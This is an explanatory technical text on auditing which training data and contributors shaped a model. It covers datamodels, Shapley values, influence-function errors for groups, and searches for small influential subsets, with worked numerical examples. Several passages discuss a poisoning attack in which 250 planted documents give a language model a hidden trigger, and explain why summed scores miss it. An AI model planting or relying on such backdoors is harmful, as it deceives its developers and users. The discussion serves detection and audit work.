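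The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The researchers trained 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of it. Each took 17 seconds on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train them all in about a week. They trained about four million models in total, including those for other subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite images. The same models can be reused for every query, because recording their behavior on a new picture requires no further training.

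On new random halves of the training data, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average behavior of 100 models trained on the same half. That figure pools thousands of test pictures of varying difficulty, but the relationship was also close to linear for individual pictures. Ilyas and colleagues say they have little theoretical explanation for why a plain sum works so well.

In a second test, which is closer to an audit, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training pictures that resembled the query or had extreme scores, then retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for the satellite images. Linear datamodels can therefore predict the effects of some removals that are very different from removing a random half of the data.

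However, a datamodel estimates average effects over newly trained models, so it can't detect influence that came from an accident of one training run.

### Contributors as the units

The regression works equally well if each x marks a contributor's whole archive instead of a single example, and it then needs far fewer training runs. With 20 main contributors, it has only 21 unknowns, so a few hundred runs might be enough. Because each archive enters and leaves as a block, the auditor doesn't have to correct for interaction among its examples. Archives differ in size, so the auditor has to decide whether a model with less data should train for fewer steps or go over the same data more often.

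Leave-one-contributor-out retraining is simpler still. The auditor trains one model on all the data, then one model per contributor with that contributor's data removed. With k contributors, this takes k + 1 runs, not counting repeats, and it measures the effect of each removal directly. However, it only measures what a contributor adds when everyone else's data is present.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over other situations too. Suppose the contributors join the training set one at a time, in random order, and the auditor trains a new model after each arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in behavior when it joins, over all possible orders:

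φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ B(S ∪ {i}) − B(S) ]

S ranges over every subset of the other contributors. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the contributors in S arrive before i. The formula measures the effect of adding data, so its sign is the opposite of a removal effect's sign.

Shapley values sum to the difference between training on everyone's data and training on nobody's. Removal effects needn't sum to anything meaningful, so Shapley values are more attractive for dividing a payment, although they can still be negative. Calculating them exactly requires training a model on every subset of contributors, which means 1,024 models for ten contributors and over a billion for thirty, so researchers estimate them from a sample of subsets. The survey by Deng and colleagues places Data Shapley in a family of methods that average a contributor's effect over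 subsets and differ in how they weight the subsets.

### When either of two contributors is enough

Suppose two websites host the same repair manual, and either copy is enough for a model to answer a question about it. The behavior measure is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

| Training data | Measured behavior | Linear datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither website | 0 | 0.25 |
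| First website only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second website only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both websites | 1 | 1.25 |

Removing either website changes nothing, so each has a removal effect of 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because whichever website is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. If the auditor draws the four subsets equally often, the best linear datamodel also gives each website 1/2, with an intercept of 1/4, and all four of its predictions are off by 0.25.

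If a website's owner wants to know how much worse the model would have been without its copy, the correct answer is 0. But 0 is a poor basis for payment, since the developer could refuse to pay either site for something it obviously got from them. Splitting the credit equally makes more sense. The datamodel's 1/2 is the average difference between models trained with and without one site when the other is present half the time. It doesn't measure the effect of removing one site from the full data.

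The zeros are dangerous in cases of sabotage because, as with the 250 poisoned documents on separate websites, only removing the copies together would expose them.

The datamodel's weights also depend on the size of the subsets. If each website is present with probability p, its weight is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.9 when p is 0.1. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same problem with pictures of planes against blue skies. If every subset contains plenty of these pictures, no single one seems to matter, even if together they matter a lot. Smaller subsets reveal the influence of large, redundant groups but make it harder to isolate the few examples behind an unusual prediction.

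The two methods also diverge as the number of copies grows. If ten websites host the manual, each gets a Shapley value of 1/10. A datamodel fitted to subsets drawn uniformly at random gives each 1/512, because a copy makes a difference only when the other nine are absent.

Shapley values can hide the fact that a contributor was indispensable. If the model needed both websites to answer, each would have a removal effect of −1, but their Shapley values would still be 1/2 each. The German answers to "Michael" were roughly like this. If neither block of lists produces any German alone, each has a Shapley value of only 36 points, half the size of its removal effect. An auditor who reports Shapley values should therefore report removal effects too.

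### How many runs a small effect needs

Averaging over random seeds reduces the chance differences between training runs, but slowly. Suppose the behavior measure varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the auditor trains R models with a contributor's data and R without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

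R ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

If σ is 0.02, detecting an effect of 0.02 takes 16 runs on each side, while detecting an effect of 0.002 takes 1,600, because the required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect size. The effect of a contributor who supplied a few pages of a large corpus may be too small to detect with any feasible number of runs.

Pairing the runs, so that each model trained without the data has the same starting weights and data order as a model trained with it, cancels much of the random variation. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs needed per side falls from 1,600 to 160. How much cancels in practice depends on how far the two runs diverge during training.

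The GPT2-small experiment in *LoRIF* used such pairs, with 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs. The training set had only 1,024 passages. When the researchers removed one, they left its batch one passage short instead of moving later passages forward, so the rest of the order stayed the same. For each of 487 queries, they compared the measured effects of 50 removals with the estimated effects. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for LoGra's scores and 0.40 for LoRIF's.

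If the scores and effects follow a joint bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that LoGra puts two passages in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the signal is real but weak. The researchers picked the 50 passages at random before scoring anything, so the test wasn't limited to easy cases. Noise in the measured effects may also explain some of the disagreement, which would make the scores look worse than they are. But each passage was about a thousandth of the training data, far more than one web page's share of a pretraining corpus. The researchers also averaged the scores over 50 trained models, while an auditor would usually have only one.

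### The linear datamodeling score

Measuring single removals takes so many runs that most researchers test attribution methods on large random subsets instead. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. The evaluator draws random subsets S₁, …, S_m of equal size, trains models on each, and calculates

score = rank correlation between Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} τᵢ and B(Sⱼ), over j = 1, …, m

where τᵢ is the method's influence score for example i, with its sign set so that a higher sum predicts a higher B. The result is then averaged over queries. A score of 1 means that the summed influence scores rank the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means that they are no help.

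Even this test typically needs hundreds or thousands of trained models, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). For GPT2-small, *LoRIF* trained five models on each of 100 subsets half the size of the training set. EK-FAC scored 0.39, while LoGra scored from 0.14 to 0.31, depending on the storage allowed for its compressed gradients.

Seed noise lowers these scores too. If the seed causes as much variation as the choice of subset, even perfect predictions would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging five runs per subset would raise that to 0.91. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains on each subset with several seeds, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a statistical correction for the remaining noise.

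A high score is good evidence about random subsets, but it can be nearly irrelevant to sabotage. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of millions. A random half will contain about 125 of them, nearly always between 100 and 150, so in practice the evaluator will never train a model on none or all of them. A method could score very well and still be completely wrong about the effect of removing all 250.

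Adding up scores can also fail on ordinary subsets. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where a behavior appears only if the model is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair has the same total, but only four of the six pairs produce the behavior. A datamodel that allowed for interactions between groups could rank all six pairs correctly.

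The equal size of the subsets creates a further problem for contributors. Adding a constant to every example's score changes all the subset sums by the same amount, so the linear datamodeling score stays the same, but contributors' totals can change drastically. In the earlier case of the clinic, the vendor and the forum, suppose there were 100 training examples and the contributors' totals were +0.30, +0.05 and −0.05, with positive scores meaning that the data helped. Adding 0.01 per example changes the totals to 0.31, 0.54 and 0.45. The vendor is now ahead of the clinic and the forum no longer looks harmful, yet both sets of scores get the same result on the test. The test also doesn't measure the size of effects, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

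Retraining without selected groups is a better check for an audit. *LoRIF* includes a small test of this on GPT2-small's full training set of 232,585 passages. For each of ten queries, the researchers removed the passages with the highest LoRIF scores and retrained with three seeds. Removing the top 128 passages, or 0.055% of the data, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the query by an average of 0.87. Removing the top 1%, a group 18 times as large, raised it by 2.87, only a little over three times as much. The researchers didn't test removing random groups of the same size, but removing the lowest-scoring passages lowered perplexity, so the increases weren't just a result of having less data.

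Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did include a matched random group. They trained small language models on Wikipedia sentences and examined which sentences helped the models learn 15 grammatical phenomena, leaving out sentences that directly showed the phenomenon. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency. Both retrained models had the same starting weights and data order as the original.

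Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon and in all five models that Dai and colleagues tested. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The result is more convincing because they measured it on different test sentences from the ones they had used to calculate the scores. It shows that influence scores can find a group of sentences that affects accuracy, although 60,000 sentences is a much larger group than a saboteur would need.

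### Smaller models as stand-ins

Retraining a much smaller model reduces the compute needed, but this works only if data affects small and large models similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* with language models of 40 million to 760 million weights. They trained each size on ten datasets, six of which came from a single source such as Wikipedia, and measured the loss on six sets of test text.

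Models with 57 million weights generally gave much the same ranking of the datasets as the largest models, with 175 times less compute. At 40 million weights and 370 times less compute, agreement was still high on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of questions and answers. A small model could help predict the largest models' ranking even on tasks where its accuracy was no better than guessing, because its loss still varied with the training data.

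The researchers also tried using small models to score individual training examples, this time with image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using models 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19, though even 0.21 indicates low accuracy.

The language-model result is encouraging for a contributor audit, but indirect. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced the entire training set, a far bigger change than removing one contributor, and small effects may not carry over as well from small models to large ones. Agreement between model sizes also varied by question, especially on SQuAD. Before relying on a small model, an auditor could train models of two or three intermediate sizes and check that the contributors' effects stay in the same order.

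### Shapley values within one run

In-run Shapley values avoid retraining. For each update in the real training run, they divide the resulting change in the behavior measure among the examples in the batch. To a first approximation, each example's share is its own gradient's part of the change, as in TracIn, and the method adds up these shares over the whole run. It needs logging during training, as *LoRIF* notes in its overview of attribution methods, so an auditor can't apply it afterward to a model whose developer didn't keep those logs.

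In-run values depend on the order of the data. Suppose the one-parameter model from the previous section trains on the value 10 twice, once from each of two contributors. Each step moves the parameter halfway to 10, from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. The in-run values are 5 for the first contributor and 2.5 for the second. Retraining without either one would leave the parameter at 5, so both have a removal effect of −2.5, and ordinary Shapley values would give them 3.75 each. The in-run values describe what happened in the actual run, but payments based on them would favor the first contributor only because the shuffle put that contributor's data first.

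### STRIDE

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) keep the regression on subsets but replace the retrained models with small adjustments to the finished one. For each random subset, they train a small matrix that uses the model's internal activations to shift its output. They train it to improve predictions on the subset's text without changing predictions on other text. At query time, they apply each matrix in turn and record how much the loss changes. A penalized regression, much like the one for datamodels, then gives each example's score.

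In the largest setting, STRIDE estimates about 11.4 million scores from 1,000 measurements. This is possible only if nearly all the true scores are zero and the effects of examples are additive. For about 50 influential examples, the theory requires on the order of 600 measurements. Training the matrices also rewards additive responses, so STRIDE is poorly suited to cases like the two copies of the manual.

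On language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE had linear datamodeling scores of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra. STRIDE took about 10 hours for the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGra. The speedup is useful, but the scores are still low.

There is also some doubt about whether STRIDE measures the effects of retraining. Dagli and colleagues present it as imitating those effects, but it learns its matrices without any retrained models to imitate. The matrices show how the finished model responds to a push toward certain text, which may differ from how the model would have turned out without that text. For a typical pretraining query, only about 55 examples received a nonzero score. Almost every contributor would therefore get exactly zero, partly because the regression penalizes nonzero scores.

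Other checks gave mixed results. A training step on the highest-scoring examples affected the query only slightly differently from a step on random examples, and the difference was not always in the same direction. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on web text with leaked math problems mixed in, then looked for each problem's training copy among the most extreme scores. STRIDE found 33% of the copies and LoGra found 62%, but together they found 74%. STRIDE may therefore be more useful for suggesting more examples to test by retraining than for measuring contributors' influence.

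## Adding up examples into contributors

Most attribution methods score single training examples, so an auditor who wants a score for a contributor usually adds up the scores of the examples that contributor supplied. The auditor can score each example once and then total the scores by author, website or vendor with almost no extra computation. But the total can be far from the effect of removing the whole contribution, even when each example's score is accurate.

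### Why the scores are additive

For a set of examples S, the influence-function estimate becomes

estimated removal effect of S = (1/n) ∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_{z∈S} ∇L(z, θ*)

The query gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every example, so the estimate for the set is the sum of its members' estimates. As Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and isn't a property of retraining.

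The derivation lowers the weight of every example in S by a tiny amount, ε, and keeps only the terms proportional to ε. An interaction between two examples depends on both weights changing, so it is proportional to ε² and drops out. The formula then extrapolates from this tiny change to full removal, where the interactions may be large.

### A contributor with half the data

Suppose the model is again a single number, fitted by minimizing half the squared error. The data are five 10s from one contributor and five 0s from everyone else. The behavior measure is the fitted number, which is the mean, 5. Without the contributor's examples the mean would be 0, so the removal effect is −5.

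At the mean, the gradient of the loss on each 10 is 5 − 10 = −5 and the curvature is 1. Each 10 therefore has an influence score of (1/10) × (−5) = −0.5. The five scores add up to −2.5, which is half the true effect.

The same calculation works for any contributor with m of the n examples. Let a be the average of its values, b the average of everyone else's, and μ the overall mean. The true removal effect is b − μ, which equals m(b − a)/n. The summed influence is m(μ − a)/n. Since μ − a = (n − m)(b − a)/n, it follows that

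summed influence = (n − m)/n × true removal effect

The summed score is 99% of the true effect for a contributor with 1% of the data, but only 10% for one with 90%. This bias can change how contributors rank. In the earlier data of nine 0s and one 10, one contributor might have supplied the 10 and another six of the 0s. Removing the 10 lowers the mean from 1 to 0, and removing the six 0s raises it from 1 to 2.5. The second change is larger, but the summed scores are −0.9 for the 10 and only +0.6 for the six 0s.

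Better scores for single examples wouldn't fix this. In the case with five 10s, retraining on the full data without one of them moves the mean from 5 to 4.44, a change of −0.56. Five such changes add up to −2.78, which is too small because removing all five 10s changes the mean by −5. If we start from the data without the contributor, adding one 10 to the five 0s raises the mean by 1.67. Five times that is 8.33, which is too large because adding all five raises the mean by only 5.

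### Redundancy, complementarity and cancellation

Examples are redundant when they teach the model nearly the same thing. The two websites with the same repair manual were an extreme case: each had a removal effect of 0, but removing both destroyed the model's ability to answer. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for identical copies of one example in a simple classifier. To a close approximation, the true effect of removing k copies is their summed influence divided by 1 − kh, where h is the share of the curvature in that example's direction that one copy supplies. The sum therefore underestimates the true effect more when less similar data remains after the removal. If h is 1%, the sum for ten copies is 90% of the true effect, but the sum for 90 copies is only 10% of it.

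Additive scores can also over-count near-duplicates, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* describes. A developer choosing data to add may pick ten copies of a useful page and get little more benefit than from one, whereas an auditor estimating the effect of removing ten copies may find almost none.

Complementary examples have the opposite problem, because they produce the behavior only together. In the experiment with German answers for "Michael", the removal effects of the two blocks of lists add up to about −144 percentage points, twice the size of the whole behavior. If one contributor had supplied both blocks, the sum would have overstated that contributor's influence by a factor of two.

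Cancellation, by contrast, can occur even when the sum is correct. Suppose a website's recipes help a model answer cooking questions and have scores totaling +0.40, while its comment threads make the answers worse and have scores totaling −0.39. The site's score is +0.01, about the same as that of a site the model learned nothing from. That may be the right estimate of the effect of removing the whole site, but it doesn't show that the developer could improve the model by removing only the comments.

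Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, suggest measuring the spread of influence scores within a group, which the sum hides. For a chosen behavior, their measure is half the variance of those scores. In three small models, groups with more variance also tended to have larger errors in their summed scores. An auditor could report this spread next to each contributor's total with almost no extra computation.

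Cancellation also makes the sign of a total unreliable, since the bias may shrink the positive and negative parts by different amounts. Suppose a model fits two separate numbers, each to ten values, and the behavior measure is their sum. For the first number, a contributor supplied nine 10s and someone else supplied a 0. For the second, the contributor supplied a single −20 and others supplied nine 0s. Removing the contributor changes the first number from 9 to 0 and the second from −2 to 0, so the true effect is −9 + 2 = −7. The summed influence is −0.9 + 1.8 = +0.9. The formula shrinks the first part tenfold because the contributor supplied most of that number's data, but it shrinks the second part by only a tenth.

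### When no single document matters

The poisoning attack that Souly and colleagues studied worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. An invented curve that fits both results is

rate of gibberish after the trigger = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k − 175)/10))

where k is the number of poisoned documents. With all 250 the rate is 99.9%. Removing one document lowers it by about 0.006 percentage points, too little to detect with any realistic number of training runs. Adding up the 250 single effects gives a total of about −1.5 points. Removing all 250 documents together lowers the rate by 99.9 points.

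Here the auditor could avoid the error by measuring the behavior in log-odds, the logarithm of rate/(1 − rate). On this curve the log-odds equals (k − 175)/10, so each document changes it by −0.1, and adding the single effects gives exactly the right total, −25. The single effects on the rate were tiny only because the rate was already close to its maximum.

If the threshold lies in the training itself, changing the measure doesn't help. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt changes in how models acquire knowledge as the proportions of the training mixture change, including in experiments with synthetic biographies. If a source is well above the level at which the model starts to learn from it, removing one page may not change any measure. An auditor would have to remove a large part of the source to see that the model depends on it.

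### How summed scores did on real data

Koh and colleagues tested summed influence on logistic regressions trained on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, then retrained the model without each group. They tried to make the test hard by choosing groups likely to change the model, such as groups of examples that shared a feature or that all had high influence on the same test example.

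Koh and colleagues' summed scores ranked groups surprisingly well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the measured effects. But the estimated sizes of the effects were often badly wrong, and usually too small. The main exception was groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. The loss curves upward, so a straight-line estimate tends to overstate a fall in loss, which counteracts the usual underestimate.

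The method also worked fairly well for real contributors. For crowdworkers who wrote examples for a language dataset, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence.

These results support using summed scores to rank contributors to a simple model, but not to calculate how much each one mattered. Even the ranking may be wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the summed scores had the wrong sign or barely correlated with the estimated effects of removal. They also tested only groups that held at most a quarter of the data. In the model that fits a mean, the bias factor for groups that small is between 0.75 and 1, which would rarely change the order. A vendor that supplied most of a fine-tuning set would be well outside that range.

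### Putting the missing curvature back

The sum for the five 10s is too small because it ignores the curvature that disappears with them, as in the earlier case of nine 0s and a 10. Here the curvature falls from 1 to 0.5, and dividing −2.5 by 0.5 gives −5. The general form of this correction is called a Newton step:

estimated shift in the weights = (1/n) (H − C)⁻¹ Σ_{z∈S} ∇L(z, θ*)

Here C is the part of the Hessian that comes from the examples in S. The result is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is for the mean. It was also very close to the measured effect in most of the experiments by Koh and colleagues, even where the summed influence was far off.

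Each group needs its own matrix inversion, which rules out checking millions of possible groups. But an audit of 20 named contributors needs only 20 inversions, which is feasible for a small model.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, showed when the Newton step is worth this extra computation. They studied logistic regression with random features, where a model has d weights and the auditor removes k random examples. When d is much larger than k, the error from summing influence is roughly √(d/k) times the error of the Newton step. With 10,000 weights and a group of 100 examples, the error is about ten times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that d and k are both far below the square root of the number of training examples, which is not true of large language models.

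Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed a correction that avoids the new inversion. They keep the terms proportional to ε² in the derivation, and they increase the weight of the remaining examples so that the total stays constant. If Δ is the shift that the ordinary formula predicts and p is the group's share of the examples, the corrected shift is

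[(1 − 2p) Δ + H⁻¹ C Δ] / (1 − p)²

For the five 10s, p and C are both 0.5 and Δ is −2.5, so the correction gives exactly −5. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction raised the scores' correlation with measured effects by more than 55% when half the training data was removed. The gain was small for small random groups but larger for groups of examples from the same class, whose removal changes the model more. In a neural network with two hidden layers, both the ordinary and the corrected scores were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the effects of retraining.

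### Models with more weights than examples

The underestimate can be severe even for a tiny group if the model has about as many weights as training examples, or more. One example may then supply most of the curvature in some direction, and the ordinary formula treats that curvature as if it would remain after the example is removed.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each example's score for the curvature that the example itself supplied. In logistic regression and similar models, this means multiplying the predicted shift by

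1 / (1 − h)

where h is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies. An example with a leverage of 0.01 gets almost the same score as before, while one with a leverage of 0.8 gets five times its old score. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of weights. With half as many weights as examples, the average leverage is therefore 0.5, and a typical score is only half as large as it should be.

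The rescaled scores are also additive, so they are as convenient as the original ones, but they still ignore curvature that several removed examples share. Each of the five 10s has a leverage of 0.1, which changes its score from −0.5 to −0.56 and the total from −2.5 to −2.78. This total matches the sum of the effects of removing the 10s one at a time. The method works best when each example has its own direction, which is more likely in models with many weights, and worst when a contributor's documents repeat one another.

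The table applies these corrections to the contributor with five 10s and to the contributor in the two-number model.

| Method | Five 10s | Two-number model |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | −2.50 | +0.90 |
| Rescaled influence | −2.78 | +1.00 |
| Correction by Basu and colleagues | −5.00 | −2.52 |
| Newton step | −5.00 | −7.00 |
| Retraining | −5.00 | −7.00 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaling on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training data. One task, telling dogs from fish, had 1,800 examples and 2,048 features. The rescaled scores were generally close to the measured effects, while the ordinary scores were usually too small. Rescaling also gave much better predictions of the effect of removing a single mislabeled picture, which matters to a developer looking for outsized influence.

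Their work helps explain the good rankings in the earlier experiments. If most examples have similar leverage, ordinary scores are too small by about the same factor, which preserves their order. But in one new task, telling cats from dogs, the factor needed to correct the scores varied widely between kinds of groups, and the ordinary scores ranked the groups wrongly. Real contributors could differ similarly. An archive in a rare language may have much higher leverage than a news site that repeats what hundreds of others published, so ordinary scores would underrate the archive more. All these tests used logistic regression, which Rubinstein and Hopkins treat as a stand-in for larger models.

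### Interactions in the behavior measure

The estimated removal effect can be wrong even when the estimate of the new weights is perfect, because the formula also approximates the behavior measure as linear in the weights. Suppose the measure is half the squared error on a new value of 5, for the model trained on the five 10s and five 0s. The model predicts 5, so the measure and the query gradient are both 0, and every training example has a score of 0. Yet removing the 10s moves the prediction to 0 and raises the measure to 12.5.

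Heo and colleagues add the curvature of the behavior measure, H_B, to the estimate:

estimated removal effect = ∇B(θ*)ᵀ Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_B Δ

The shift Δ is the sum of the shifts from the individual examples, so the second term includes a contribution from every pair of examples in the group. When the curvature is positive, a pair that pushes the weights in the same direction increases this term, and a pair that pushes in opposite directions decreases it. For the five 10s, the term is ½ × 2.5² = 3.125. That is better than 0 but only a quarter of the true 12.5, because Δ is half as large as it should be. When the behavior measure is the fitted number, H_B is 0, so the term is also 0.

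In a two-class classifier, two examples with similar inputs are redundant if their labels agree. If their labels differ, they are complementary, because together they show where one class ends and the other begins.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with full retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples that are hard for additive methods. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The interaction term gave the best rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than summed influence. Also adding the correction by Basu and colleagues either made little difference or made the results much worse. A likely reason is that a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weights on its data change, which would make a second-order formula for that change unreliable.

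The same researchers also used the interaction term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. For each of seven tasks, each method picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 19% when fine-tuned on the examples with the highest ordinary influence, 47% on random examples and 53% on examples chosen with the interaction term. Averaged over the seven tasks, the scores were 57%, 63% and 67%. This is good evidence that ignoring redundancy does harm in larger models too, but the experiment tested which data to add, and no one measured the effect of removing a contributor from Llama-3.1-8B.

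Choi and colleagues try to improve the estimate by dividing a group into clusters of examples that push the weights in similar directions. Before any adjustment, the clusters' effects add up to the original score. The method then scales each cluster's effect by its own multiplier, chosen to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. In the two-number model, such multipliers could enlarge the −0.9 much more than the +1.8, which would correct the sign.

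In a digit classifier, Choi and colleagues split each of 100 random groups into two clusters and compared the clusters' effects on the ten digits. The two clusters' effects were typically unrelated, and in one group they had opposite signs for several digits. Using a separate multiplier for each cluster instead of one for the whole group raised the median R² (which is 1 when predictions match in size as well as order) from 0.891 to 0.945 for the dog-and-fish classifier. Two multipliers also did better than one in the other two models tested, though the gains were small. However, the researchers compared their predictions with the proximal Bregman response, which describes a finished model that unlearns the group, so the results don't show whether the method also gets closer to the effect of retraining.

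### Scoring a whole group at once

Calculating a separate gradient for each document is wasteful if the auditor only wants totals. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calculates one gradient for the summed loss of each group of documents. This made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster, depending on the setting. The largest model in the paper was BERT, a small language model by current standards.

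For influence functions with a fixed Hessian, a group's score is exactly the sum of its members' scores, so the shortcut saves time but keeps all the bias. It can also save storage. For the 110-billion-weight model discussed earlier, one compressed gradient per contributor would take about 4.6 megabytes, so 1,000 contributors would need 4.6 gigabytes instead of petabytes. The auditor could then score new queries with little compute but couldn't tell which of a contributor's documents mattered.

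The shortcut can change the scores for methods that also estimate the curvature from the training gradients. If two examples in a group have gradients of +3 and −3, their squares add up to 18, but the group's gradient is 0 and so is its square. Ley and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping examples with similar gradients, which worked better than random groups in their tests. But an auditor has to group examples by contributor, and a large website may contain examples with very different gradients.

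*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates each group's influence as a whole instead of adding up scores for its examples. For each group, it fine-tunes the finished model to forget that group's data while keeping its behavior on the rest. It then compares the original and altered models using a lower bound on the probability that each gives to a generated image. Unlearning the whole group together allows for interactions within the group, and each altered model can be reused for every later query.

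GUDA was tested on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. To make a model forget a class of pictures, GUDA trains it to turn noisy versions of those pictures into similar pictures from the other classes. One experiment used a generator trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and compared the scores for 2,048 generated images with the results of retraining without each class. GUDA picked the same most influential class as retraining for 73% of the images, and took 2 hours where retraining took 208. The best gradient-based method agreed with retraining on 72% of the images but took 35 hours. Choosing the class whose pictures looked most similar to the generated image agreed with retraining on 66%.

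The second test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. GUDA picked the most influential of the 16 scored styles for 46% of the images, compared with 34% for similarity and about 6% for guessing. Here the reference models also started from the pretrained Stable Diffusion, so the test measured the influence of a style's fine-tuning data, not of similar pictures from pretraining.

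These results are more useful for identifying a main contributor than for dividing credit among all of them. The rank correlation with retraining across all groups was only 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for the artistic styles. The scores also depend on the unlearning method. When Murata and colleagues used a different one on CIFAR-10, agreement on the most influential class fell from 73% to 62%, so an auditor's choice of method can change which contributor gets the most credit.

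## Searching for a small set of examples that changes the result

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular contributor can ask whether there is a small part of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion or a behavior. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a quick way to check this in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They designed it for economists, whose policy advice often depends on whether one estimated effect is positive or negative.

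### Score, sort, sum and refit

The auditor first chooses the largest fraction of the data to remove, such as 1%, and the change that would matter, such as a flipped sign. The method then has four steps:

1. Calculate an influence score for every example.
2. Sort the examples by score.
3. Add up the most extreme scores in the chosen direction, up to the chosen fraction.
4. If the total is large enough, remove those examples and refit the model to see whether the change really happens.

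The search is fast because influence scores are additive, so the group of ten examples with the largest estimated effect is the ten with the most extreme scores.

Suppose the data are 990 values of −0.1 and ten values of 12, and the conclusion is that their mean is positive. The mean is 0.021. For a mean, the influence score of a value is (mean − value)/n, so each 12 has a score of −0.01198 and each −0.1 has a score of +0.00012. Removing one 12 isn't enough to make the mean negative, but two have a total score of −0.02396, which predicts a new mean of −0.00296. Refitting without them gives −3/998, or −0.00301, very close to the prediction. The sign therefore depends on 0.2% of the data. Removing random pairs would hardly ever reveal this, because only 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs flip the sign.

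### Results that depend on a few households

Broderick and her co-authors applied the method to a trial of microcredit (small loans for people with little access to banks) that covered 16,561 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had a score of +4.95, and removing it changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to +7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

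The original estimate was not significantly different from zero, so its fragile sign isn't very surprising. But some much clearer results were fragile too. In a study of about 22,000 people in Oregon, winning a lottery for public health insurance improved seven measures of health. For most of these measures, removing around 0.5% of the people reversed the sign of the effect. For one, removing just ten people made the result insignificant. Other findings were far more robust. In a study of cash grants in Mexico, reversing one of the estimated effects on poor households required removing 6.6% of the data.

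Standard errors shrink as a dataset grows, but the effect of removing a fixed fraction of the data does not, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. If the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, removing the highest 1% lowers the mean by about 0.027. With a million values, a mean of 0.02 is 20 standard errors above zero, yet removing the highest 1% makes it negative. An auditor who finds a small set that changes the result in a huge corpus therefore can't conclude that anyone tampered with the corpus.

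### How the search misses influential sets

The scores can fail even in a regression with one input. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, scattered 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added one point at a million on both axes. Its high leverage pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1. The fitted line then passes almost exactly through the added point, so the point's error and influence score are both close to zero. The method removed an ordinary point and missed that removing the added one would change the slope's sign. Correcting each score for leverage, as rescaled influence functions do, solves this case.

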